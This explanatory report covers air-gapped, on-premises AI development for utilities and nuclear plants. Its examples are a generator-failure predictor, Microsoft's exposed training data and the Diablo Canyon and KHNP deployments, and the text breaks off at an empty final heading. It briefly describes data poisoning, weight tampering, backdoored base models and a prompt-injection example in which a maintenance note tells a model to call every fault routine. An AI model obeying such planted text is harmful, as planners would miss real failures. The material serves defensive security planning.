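# Air-Gapped, In-House Development of AI Models for Critical Infrastructure

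## What it means to develop a model behind an air gap

Companies that run power grids, nuclear plants, water works and pipelines increasingly use AI to help decide when machines need repair and to forecast electricity demand. Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI for both tasks, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. These models learn from records of how the plant behaves. The usual tools for building them rely on an internet connection, because cloud services supply the computing power and public repositories supply the software and ready-made models.

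An operator can develop a model on its own computers behind an air gap, which means that they have no connection to outside networks and data crosses only on physical media such as disks and USB drives. In-house development means that the operator's own staff build or train the model. Combining the two is a security control intended to shrink the attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker could enter a system, alter it or take data from it. How well it works depends on details such as which machines are behind the gap and which files still have to be brought in.

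### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as generators, valves and circuit breakers. The 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how these systems differ from office IT. A turbine controller, unlike an office computer, usually cannot reboot in the middle of the day, and engineers plan its outages days or weeks ahead. OT components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office hardware. Both the vendor and the operator must test software changes that an IT department would push out automatically. Office security programmes prioritise confidentiality, then integrity, then availability, whereas OT puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality.

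Early OT systems were normally isolated, running proprietary protocols on specialised hardware with no link to anything else. Cheap Ethernet and internet protocols have since replaced much of that technology, and NIST now warns that relying on air gaps "is not enough". The warning concerns plants that are connecting their OT to office networks, so it is a stronger argument against trusting a gap that has closed unnoticed than against trusting a real one. AI is part of the reason the gaps are closing. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, lists predictive maintenance and real-time analytics among the benefits that encourage operators to connect more of their systems.

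Engineers commonly describe the layers of an industrial network with the Purdue model. Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators that measure and change the physical process. Level 1 contains local controllers that automatically regulate a single machine or line, and Level 2 contains the supervisory software and screens that operators use to monitor and control the process. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database that stores past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring layers, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at Level 1.

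Operators use AI at every layer, but the type of AI varies. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models that learn from measurements. Operators mostly use large language models, which work with text, at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from OT.

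### A model that predicts generator failures

CISA's guidance includes a fictional business assessment for a power company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. The company has past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth.

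The assessment names only one harm, that the company might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the worse error, which is failing to predict a breakdown. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory study by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, lists missed failures and the unexpected outages that follow, but still places predictive maintenance in the lowest of its four consequence ranks and autonomous grid control in the highest. A maintenance planner reads the forecast and decides what to do, so a bad forecast does not open a circuit breaker by itself. The generator model is therefore a low-consequence case, and a security measure that makes sense for it probably makes more sense for a model that controls equipment directly.

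To build the model, staff first export years of temperature, vibration and voltage readings from the historian and join them to the work orders that record what broke and when. They label each generator's data for each day 1 if a failure followed within 30 days and 0 if none did. This takes people who know the plant, because a zero reading may mean that a sensor was offline, as Stewart and colleagues point out. Generators rarely fail, so the company may have few failures to train the model on. It can add simulated failures, or ask the manufacturer or other utilities for data on theirs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), written at Sandia National Laboratories, observes that collecting and labelling enough data is too hard and expensive for most organisations, which then rely on public or commercial datasets.

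Next the company chooses its software and, if it wants one, a base model to start from. A predictor that uses only sensor readings can be trained from scratch, for instance as a set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Technicians often write maintenance notes as free text. To turn these into usable data, the company might take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers, and fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Both approaches need a programming framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the many packages it depends on, and drivers for the graphics processors that do the arithmetic. One command fetches most of this on a connected machine, but behind an air gap somebody has to list every piece, download it elsewhere, check it and carry it in.

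In training, the program feeds past readings to the model, compares the predicted probability of failure with the label, and adjusts the model's weights a little to reduce the error. The weights are numbers, and after many rounds the company has a file of them that anyone with access can copy. The file also retains some information about the data, and CISA cautions that measurements that would otherwise be short-lived may persist in it in statistical form.

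Staff then test the model on records they held back from training, preferably from the most recent years, and decide how high the predicted risk must be before the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but sends crews out on more false alarms. Stewart and colleagues advise running a new model for some months in "shadow mode", where it works alongside the human planners but nobody acts on its recommendations.

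To install the model, the company copies the weights and a program that can run them to a Level 3 server that can read the historian. Sometimes the company must first compress the model to fit a smaller machine, and Smith and Ingram count that conversion as a separate point of attack. The model then takes in new readings and produces a risk score for each generator. It should also log its inputs and outputs. Many operators seem to do this poorly. One expert told Wilden that most power companies would be unable to trace which data an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why.

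These steps have to be repeated because generators age, crews replace parts, and operating patterns shift. A model trained on the old conditions then predicts the new ones less accurately, which engineers call drift. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating the model perhaps every year, or after any major change to the system. Each round brings in new data and often new software, so an air gap that covers only the first training run gives rather little protection.

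### Where the computers are, who builds the model, where it runs

Discussions of "in-house" or "on-premises" AI often conflate three decisions that an operator can make separately: where to keep the data and training computers, who builds the model, and where the finished model runs. The operator's own staff, a vendor, or the two together can build the model; these are also the sourcing options in the nine agencies' guidance.

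In-house development and local operation can occur separately. A power company's own engineers can train a model on rented cloud computers, which is in-house development with the data off site. A vendor can train a model in its own offices and deliver it to run in the plant. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar case: the meter manufacturer Itron is adding Nvidia processors to its devices so that AI models can run at the customer's meter. The utility need not have built the models or the hardware for the computation to be local.

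Whether a model is "in-house" can depend on who is using it. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity supplier, launched a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite, which its promoters describe as a "secure, in-house AI model". Dairyland also offers it as a service to other rural cooperatives. The description may be accurate for Dairyland, but a cooperative that subscribes is using an outside supplier's system and can't tell from the word "in-house" where its data goes.

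The term "on-premises" is similarly imprecise. It means that the computers are at the operator's own site, but they may still have an internet connection. Stewart and colleagues, who sort deployments by where the model and the data reside, credit the fully on-premises type with "total control" and do not divide it into connected and isolated versions. That distinction may not matter much for budgeting, but it matters a great deal for security, because an internet connection gives remote attackers a possible route to the server no matter who owns the building.

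### Five degrees of isolation

It helps to put the possible arrangements for the training computers in order, from the most exposed to the least.

1. The company uses an outside firm's model over the internet. Sensor readings or maintenance notes travel to the provider, and answers come back. The data and the weights both sit on somebody else's machines.
2. The company trains its own model in its own account in a public cloud. Its staff decide who has access, but the provider runs the hardware, and staff reach everything through the internet.
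3. The company trains on its own servers, which have internet access. The data stays in the building unless a person or a program sends it out, and software arrives by ordinary download.
4. The company trains on an isolated network with a one-way link, a device that lets data pass in one direction only. Everything that has to travel the other way goes on physical media.
5. The company disconnects the training network completely and moves everything on physical media, in both directions.

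Only the last of these is an air gap in the strict sense, but the term is often used more loosely. TechTarget applies it to total physical separation, to separate networks that share a room or rack, and to "logical" air gaps, in which encryption and access rules divide a single network. A logical air gap may work well, but it consists of software settings, and an attacker who can change those settings can cross it.

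One-way links, or data diodes, come near to an air gap while letting data flow continuously. NIST defines the hardware as letting data move from one network to another while being physically unable to send anything back. Software on either side imitates the two-way communication that ordinary databases need. China's rules for power control systems rely on devices of this kind. A diode is stricter than NCSC's advice that every connection should start from inside the OT network. That advice stops outsiders from starting a connection, but a connection started from inside still carries replies back in.

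A diode's protection depends on which way it points. A diode pointing out of the plant lets sensor data leave but blocks commands from coming back through it, which protects the generators but doesn't keep the readings secret. If it points into the training network, data can enter but can't leave by that route. This protects the network's secrets, although a malicious file can still get in. The power company could use one device for both purposes by putting the plant on the sending side and an otherwise isolated training network on the receiving side. The historian could then send data to the training computers all day, and an intruder on those computers would have no network path back to the plant.

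Each step down the list has drawbacks. Stewart and colleagues write that the public cloud offers the fastest access to new tools and is easy to expand, while on-premises systems require high capital spending, are a burden to maintain and expand more slowly. Disconnecting a system also means moving files by hand.

### What still has to cross the boundary

No development network is sealed. Suppose the power company trains models on an isolated network, separate from its offices and the plant's control systems. Over a few years, the following has to pass in and out of that network.

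| Direction | What crosses | In the generator example | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | Plant data | Historian readings and maintenance records | At the start and before each retraining |
| In | Outside data | Failure records from the manufacturer or other utilities | Occasionally |
| In | Base model | An open-weight language model to read technicians' notes | Once, then at each replacement |
| In | Software | Operating system, training framework, packages, drivers | At the start |
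| In | Updates | Security patches, new versions, fresh malware signatures | Regularly, for as long as the network exists |
| In | Hardware | Servers, graphics processors, spare disks | At the start and after breakdowns |
| Out | Finished model | Weights, and the program that runs them, bound for the plant | At each release |
| Out | Results | Test reports and trial forecasts for planners | At each release |
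| Out | Logs | Training records and error reports for auditors or off-site diagnosis | As needed |
| Out | Retired equipment | Failed disks that may still hold data | After breakdowns |

More material crosses the air gap into the isolated system than newcomers tend to expect, and the company's own staff wrote very little of it. Updates are especially awkward because skipping them lets known flaws accumulate on the isolated machines, while installing them brings in outside code on a regular schedule.

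Where no link exists, these things travel on portable media. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) covers the same kind of transfer in ordinary OT, where staff carry firmware updates into isolated networks and bring logs out. It recommends that organisations buy and label their own drives, treat any other drive as untrusted, scan media before and after use, switch on write protection when a machine only needs to read the drive, and reformat a drive before using it on different equipment. The power company would also want a staging area, a separate system that holds and checks incoming files before they enter the isolated network.

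NIST also recommends comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the file on the drive matches the one the supplier published, nobody altered the file in transit. A match does not show that the supplier's file was harmless to begin with, and for a base model with billions of weights, that is much harder to establish than whether the file was altered.

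### What an attacker could gain

Security specialists divide the harm into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity and loss of availability. NIST's 2004 US federal standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, a glossary record of the same standard, defines a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system".

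In the generator example, a breach of confidentiality could expose both the operational data and the model. CISA notes that gathering operational data in one place creates its own risk, since an attacker can use it to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. Any network diagrams and safety documents stored with the readings stay useful to an adversary for years. Stewart and colleagues describe an attacker who clones a maintenance model and uses it to guess upcoming outages and equipment replacements. Knowing which generator is about to fail would help a saboteur plan an attack or a trader bet on power prices.

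Integrity attacks change a model's output, and they can happen at almost every stage of its development and use. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data so that the model makes errors, such as treating rising vibration as harmless. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly; Stewart and colleagues give the example of tampering that makes a model less sensitive to thermal spikes. A base model may already contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. After installation, false sensor readings can make a sound model produce wrong results, and someone who intercepts the output can change "repair now" to "repair later". These attacks can cause a generator to break without warning, or lead crews to shut down healthy machines until they stop believing the alarms.

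Availability is the company's smallest concern here. An attacker might delete the model, slow it down or, as Smith and Ingram describe, flood the system with false positives until its output is useless. The planners would then go back to their old maintenance schedule. Because the model forecasts 30 days ahead, losing it for an afternoon would change almost nothing, whereas for a model that helped to isolate faults on the grid, even a minute's outage at the wrong time would be unacceptable.

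The usual OT ranking, with availability near the top and confidentiality at the bottom, therefore suits the plant better than the network where the company trains its model. The training network can stop for a week without anyone losing power. It holds a concentrated record of the plant's weaknesses and a model file that the plant will later rely on, so confidentiality and integrity matter more there than availability. Disconnecting the network removes a remote thief's easiest way to get the data out, but it protects much less against a corrupted file that the company's own staff carry in.

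## Microsoft's exposed training data and the risks of cloud development

Between July 2020 and June 2023, a download link published by Microsoft's AI researchers exposed about 38 terabytes of the company's private files. The researchers had put code for image-recognition models on GitHub and told readers to download the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. Staff at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* came out in September 2023, together with an account in which Microsoft (2023) confirms the main facts and plays down their importance.

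### How one link opened the whole account

The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token, a signed string of text that grants access to files in an Azure account. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when the token expires. The researchers needed only read access to one folder to share a few models, but their token gave full control of the entire storage account. It was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to October 2051.

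Azure still showed the account as private, so an administrator who checked it would have seen nothing wrong. The user's own browser signs this type of token, so Azure has no record that it exists. Cancelling a token requires changing the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Microsoft ran a scanner that searched its public code for such links. The scanner found this one, but the result was wrongly marked as a false alarm.

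Microsoft maintains that Azure had no flaw and that an employee mishandled a secret. Wiz blames the practice of using these tokens for any outside sharing, because nobody can keep track of them. Both can be true, but Wiz's explanation better accounts for why the link stayed active for three years. Microsoft cancelled the link within two days of Wiz's report.

The exposed files included backups of two former employees' computers, which held passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft found no customer data among them. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reports that a criminal used the link, but misuse may have gone unrecorded because Azure records the use of such tokens only if logging is turned on for the account. The backups were unrelated to the image-recognition models but were stored in the same account. Wiz recommends using a separate account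 for anything meant for outsiders.

Full control also meant that anyone with the link could overwrite files. People were downloading models from this account and loading them into their own programs. The files used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that loads a pickle file may run those instructions. An attacker could have replaced a model with a version that also installed malicious software, and users following Microsoft's own directions would have had little reason to suspect it. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes a similar weakness in ordinary software, where overly permissive tokens could have let attackers replace releases of Microsoft's PC Manager. Neither report describes an actual attack.

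### Later exposures at AI suppliers

Errors like Microsoft's continue. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, an AI platform. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, and that no malicious access was confirmed. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents.

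Criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs open AI models for other businesses. They stole the company's internal credentials and used them to enter Uber's account, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). They took drivers' personal information, and Stan's *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (2026) counted nearly 7,900 people in state filings made by mid-November. The software company Notion said the breach also exposed some of its customers' data, including AI chat transcripts. Fireworks suspects a group that steals access to AI models in order to use or sell it. If so, the customers' data may not have been the main target. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company disclosed more than one intrusion that autumn.

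The breach at Mercor is a case closer to model development. Mercor is a contractor that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. In March 2026 attackers planted code that steals credentials in LiteLLM, a free library for connecting programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, 2026). An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database, based on court filings and the hackers' claims. It also reports that the breach may have revealed how Mercor's clients select and label their data. This is unconfirmed, but the possibility led Meta to suspend its work with Mercor.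 By July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach.

These incidents are relevant to utilities because a utility that rents the same kinds of service would depend on the same permissions, credentials and contractors. However, none of the victims was a power company, and none of the incidents involved plant data.

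### What isolation removes, moves or leaves

Isolation prevents the worst result of a wrong permission setting, which is access by outsiders, because they cannot reach the server. People on the network can still see data they shouldn't. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta paused a project that recorded employees' activity at work to train its AI, after the data became visible across the company. In-house development did not prevent this, and an air gap around the whole company would not have either. A smaller isolated network, with 20 users for example, would have limited the exposure to those users.

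The number of systems open to this kind of error is probably growing. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning firm Censys counted 63% more AI-related infrastructure exposed to the internet after nine months. Some of that increase must reflect wider use of AI, and a system visible from the internet is not necessarily unprotected.

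Isolation also removes most of the risk from stolen credentials, because a password is of little use to a remote thief who cannot reach the login page. The Fireworks case supports isolation because the thieves used the provider's credentials, so Uber could not have kept them out by protecting its own passwords. The remaining risks are insiders, visitors with stolen badges, and malicious programs that staff carry in on disks.

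Isolation does not help when the training data contains credentials for other systems. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The people who compiled the datasets had presumably collected them by accident. A technician's note that mentions a controller's password would enter an isolated training set just as easily, and anyone who later stole a disk containing that data could try the password on the controller.

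Isolation also doesn't protect a copy of the data that has already left the company's network. If the power company sends its records to a contractor for labelling, their safety depends on the contractor's security. Smith and Ingram consider data preparation especially vulnerable because it relies on outside sources, outside tools and human labellers. The remedy is for the company's own staff to do the labelling, which is part of in-house development rather than air-gapping.

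Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one physical machine and rely on software to keep them apart. Smith and Ingram's survey cites research in which an attacker extracts a model through a side channel, meaning indirect traces such as patterns of memory use on a graphics processor. A company that owns its servers doesn't share them with other customers, so it avoids this risk whether or not the servers are online. Renting a whole machine has much the same effect. But the survey also describes the Hermes Attack, in which somebody with physical access reads the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor and reconstructs the entire model. A company with its own hardware therefore has to worry more about who can physically reach it. Shared hardware caused none of the incidents above, so it is a weaker reason to leave the cloud than permissions or credentials.

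Innefu, a vendor that promotes air-gapped systems, argues in its marketing material that a cloud provider always keeps the technical ability to enter its customers' systems for maintenance or legal reasons, and that an American company's servers in India remain subject to American law. Innefu has a commercial interest in this argument, but the general point is sound. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds protects stored files, but the computers that train a model normally have to decrypt the data to use it. If a company moves to its own hardware, the cloud provider no longer has access, and the company itself decides whether to hand over data, though its own government can still compel it to. The legal gain is therefore small for an American utility leaving an American cloud provider, but it may be the main attraction for a European or Indian utility. Air-gapping the hardware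 also rules out the remote support connections that equipment vendors like to keep.

Much AI software contacts outside services by default. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a monitoring program that reports to its maker, a test suite that sends answers to a hosted model for grading, and a registry that downloads weights from a public network. The post attributes these connections to habit rather than malice, and says developers stop noticing them until the network is disconnected and the system fails. An air gap removes the network path completely. If the vendor needs error reports to fix a fault, an employee has to copy them to a disk and can read them first. A firewall that blocks all outgoing connections from a training server would stop nearly as much, provided that nobody later adds an exception.

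Information can also leak without passing through a network. RAND, a US research organisation, points out that knowledge of how a developer builds its models exists in documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak when someone sees it on a screen. RAND is writing about leading AI laboratories, but an engineer who knows which generators are failing could also reveal that in conversation.

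### What the power company has to lose

Suppose the power company trains its failure predictor in its own public cloud account, and the generator's manufacturer asks for the failure records. An engineer creates a sharing link to the whole account because that is quicker, then forgets about it. Anyone who obtains the link can now read ten years of sensor data. If the link also allows writing, they can poison the labels for the next version of the model, or replace the finished model file before the company installs it at the plant. Behind an air gap, the engineer would have to copy the records to a disk. The engineer could still copy the wrong folder, but the disk would contain only what was copied, it would go to one recipient, and the recipient could not use it to alter the original.

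How much this matters depends on what else is in the account. An attacker can learn little from most sensor readings. A bearing temperature from last March describes one machine on one day, and it becomes less useful as crews replace parts. A network diagram is more useful to an attacker because it shows which computers connect to which controllers and where the firewalls are. An intruder who has one can skip weeks of probing that defenders might have noticed.

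Control logic is the program in a controller that decides when to take actions such as opening a valve or shutting down a turbine. It shows the limits at which protection acts and the conditions under which it doesn't. An attacker who wants to damage a generator, rather than just switch it off, needs to know which values to change and which safeguards would intervene. The attacker could infer some of this from readings alone, but only with many observations. A company can change leaked passwords in an afternoon, but rearranging a network or rewriting and retesting safety logic could take months of planned outages.

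The failure predictor needs neither diagrams nor control logic, so the simplest protection is to keep them out of the training store, in the cloud or anywhere else. In practice they end up there anyway, much as the employees' backups ended up beside Microsoft's models. Engineers attach drawings to work orders. Sensor names in the historian often identify the unit and circuit, so even a plain table of readings can contain a rough map of the plant. A company that wants a language model to answer technicians' questions has a harder choice, because that model needs the manuals and drawings.

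### Which arguments need an air gap

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for running AI on isolated networks in defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The report comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, and the Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the work. They argue that language models accessed over the internet pose significant risks, including exposed training data, hidden biases and prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions that hijack it. They cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT, object that cloud providers have "complete visibility into client queries", and warn against relying on foreign companies for decision support.

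Many of these arguments support using private computers but give little reason to air-gap them. Samsung's code would have stayed inside the company if staff had used a model on Samsung's own servers, online or not. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion in July 2026 by analysing the attack records with an open-weight model on its own infrastructure. Neither the records nor the credentials in them went to an outside AI provider, and this did not require an air gap. The foreign-law argument likewise depends on who controls the hardware. Viggh and Tsagaratos mention the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which covers personal data. That includes the technicians' names in the work orders but not the vibration readings.

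Their claims about bias and prompt injection are weaker still as arguments for isolation. A downloaded model keeps its biases behind an air gap, although local weights stay the same until the company replaces them, whereas a cloud provider can change a model without warning. *IL5/6 won’t save you*, published by F5, which sells network security products, argues that prompt injection still works against models on restricted US military networks, even when the model can only read data. Someone can hide instructions in a document that the model will later process. In the generator example, a contractor's maintenance note could contain a line telling the note-reading model to classify every fault as routine. An air gap would stop that model from sending secrets to the contractor over the internet, but the false classification would still reach the planners. The part of the system that reads only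 sensor values does not follow written instructions, so this attack would not work on it.

Operational independence, another of Viggh and Tsagaratos' aims, also comes mainly from owning the computers. An in-house server that is connected to the internet can keep running during a cloud provider's outage if its software does not depend on outside services. Disconnecting the server is a good way to check for such dependencies.

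The case for an air gap, rather than just better cloud security, rests on the risk of mistakes. Well-configured private storage, with narrow permissions, short-lived links, separate accounts and working logs, would have prevented the Microsoft leak. But Microsoft wrote the guidance on how to configure Azure, employed the specialists and ran the scanner, and the link still stayed open for almost three years. A small utility can't count on doing better, though it may get more help from a good cloud provider than it could afford alone. On a connected network, one wrong setting may be enough to expose everything, and it can go unnoticed for years. Leaking 38 terabytes from a disconnected network would require someone to copy the data onto disks and carry them out of the building.

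That benefit is largest for data that would do lasting harm if leaked, such as the diagrams and control logic. For a predictor trained on sensor readings alone, a private server with outgoing connections blocked would probably give the company most of the same protection against theft and take less staff time.

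## Nuclear operators that run language models without the cloud

Some nuclear organisations already use language models on documents they will not send to a cloud provider. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California, South Korea's national nuclear operator and a Korean government research institute each run such a model on their own computers. All three started from models that an outside company had trained, so none developed its model entirely in-house.

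### Diablo Canyon's document search

PG&E runs Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the plant's licences in April 2026, but state law lets it run only through 2030, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom welcomes approval of Diablo Canyon license renewals* (2026). The plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages. PG&E estimates that staff spend some 15,000 hours a year searching them, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Investigating a problem with a single valve once took 181 working days.

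To speed this up, PG&E bought Neutron Enterprise, a search system from Atomic Canyon, a startup based near the plant. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) called it the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search model finds the passages that best match a question and a language model writes an answer or summary from them. Atomic Canyon's search models, called FERMI, score each passage and each question on the terms in a nuclear vocabulary and match the two, as Atomic Canyon's *fermi-1024* explains.

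The system runs at the plant on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Executives at both companies told The Markup (*For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*) that it would have no cloud access, to keep sensitive internal documents on site. Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory that helped develop the models, also mentions export control. US law restricts sharing nuclear technology with foreigners, which complicates storing it on servers that a cloud provider's staff abroad might access.

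The software is better described as on-premises than air-gapped. It sends nothing to outside services, but Oak Ridge describes it as running behind the customer's firewall, and it has to connect to the plant's existing records systems. PG&E chose to stay off the cloud, since Atomic Canyon offers the product on-premises, in the cloud or as a mix of the two, according to its *AI-powered innovation*. The reactor maker Westinghouse, by contrast, is combining AI tools built on its proprietary data with Google's cloud, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025).

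PG&E introduced the system in stages, first letting users search only public regulatory documents and planning to add internal ones in the third quarter of 2025. Oak Ridge's later account quotes the project's director at the plant describing a search tool built on Diablo Canyon's own documentation, so PG&E seems to have begun adding the internal documents. The tool has no part in running the reactors, and Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI doing that "right now".

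Lauderdale considers document search low-risk because a worker who can't find something can go back to the old way of looking. That is persuasive when a search returns nothing, but less so when the system writes a plausible but wrong summary, because a hurried engineer may never open the source document. The system's uses are also likely to grow. PG&E's Maureen Zawalick told Utility Dive that it could eventually help with maintenance, operations and design. The state-appointed committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon first heard of the project from the press and had no safety concerns after two fact-finding visits.

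### How Atomic Canyon built the models outside

Atomic Canyon downloaded about 53 million pages of public documents from the NRC's records database. In Power Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Has Entered the Nuclear Industry*, Lauderdale said that generally available models misread the industry's acronyms and produced false information. So the company trained its own search models on Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer, where it received 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

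Atomic Canyon's *fermi-bert-1024*, the technical description of FERMI's base model, lists the training data as 40% Wikipedia, 30% a collection of books called Books3 and 30% a subset of the NRC documents, although news reports often describe FERMI as trained on all 53 million pages. The training run used 128 processors for 10 hours. Utility Dive quotes the company's own claim that FERMI is 40% more accurate than existing products.

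An isolated operator with one good server could easily train a search model of this size, although Lauderdale said the project needed a supercomputer. The published run took 1,280 GPU-hours, which Diablo Canyon's eight processors could have finished in about a week, assuming they are at least as fast as Frontier's. The full allocation would have taken them about three and a half months. Frontier made it practical to try many versions, and it cost the startup far less than buying processors.

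There was also little reason to isolate the training, because the documents were public and Atomic Canyon released the finished models for anyone to download. The system received sensitive records only once it was running at the plant. They went into a searchable index and, as far as the published accounts show, never into FERMI's weights. An operator that can divide the work this way gets most of the confidentiality benefit of an air gap without training models behind one. The accounts don't name the language model that writes the summaries, so its origin is unclear.

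Atomic Canyon also sells NIVA, a shared assistant launched in August 2026. It searches industry-wide guidance and operating experience, while Neutron handles each station's own records inside the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, lists PG&E on the oversight committee and says partner organisations keep control of their own data and infrastructure. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted it. According to the same report, NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn are kept well away from plant operations.

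### What US nuclear rules isolate

The main US rule on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. It covers computers and networks that perform safety, security or emergency-preparedness functions, along with support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. Operators must analyse their systems, identify those the rule covers and protect them against tampering, loss of access and data exposure.

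The NRC's accompanying guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes a layered network with safety and control systems in the most protected layer. Data may flow out of that layer but not into it, and plants commonly enforce this with one-way links. The guide numbers its layers in the opposite direction from the Purdue model, so its Level 4 is the most protected and its Level 0 is the internet.

A document-search system on the business side of that boundary performs none of the listed functions, so it probably falls outside the rule. This is consistent with Lauderdale's account that Atomic Canyon briefs the NRC voluntarily and has no official relationship with it. But a tool that drafts maintenance procedures for safety equipment might count as a support system and fall under the rule, although the engineers who review each draft could catch errors before they affected the equipment. A tool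 that could write to a controller would clearly be in scope.

So the rule isolates the reactor's control systems and leaves the choice of cloud or local AI for office work largely open. The NRC has separate, tighter requirements for Safeguards Information, which includes detailed plans of a plant's guards and alarms. A computer that processes this information may not be connected to a network that unauthorised people can use, so an operator that wanted a model to search those plans would need an isolated network. PG&E told The Markup that its storage meets all NRC and Department of Energy requirements for nuclear information. Those requirements probably affect a search system more than the cybersecurity rule does.

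### Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power's closed network

Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), which runs South Korea's nuclear plants, went further than PG&E by bringing the training in-house. In December 2024 it signed a contract with Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's largest search engine. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Signs Contract to Build AI Platform* reports that Naver would install its own cloud equipment in KHNP's data centre and train Naver's language model, HyperCLOVA X, on more than 40 years of operating data and procedures. The training would take place only within a closed network. Naver had built the platform by June 2026, according to a science ministry announcement reported in Asia Business Daily's *K-AI Applied to Semiconductor, Nuclear Power, and Agricultural Sites*.

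KHNP called security the most important factor in adopting generative AI. The arrangement removes the risk of an outsider finding an open storage account, as happened to Microsoft, but Asia Business Daily overstates its protection by describing it as "fundamentally preventing data leakage". The adapted model may retain traces of the plant records, so the model file needs as much protection as the records. Naver built the platform and presumably helps to maintain it, so some of its staff would have a reason to work on the system.

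"Closed network" is also a looser term than "air gap". It usually means a network separated from the internet, but such a network may serve thousands of employees at many sites, and the reports don't describe how data or updates enter KHNP's. The company's platform is on-premises and isolated from the internet to some degree, and an outside company does much of the development.

### AtomicGPT on an air-gapped computer

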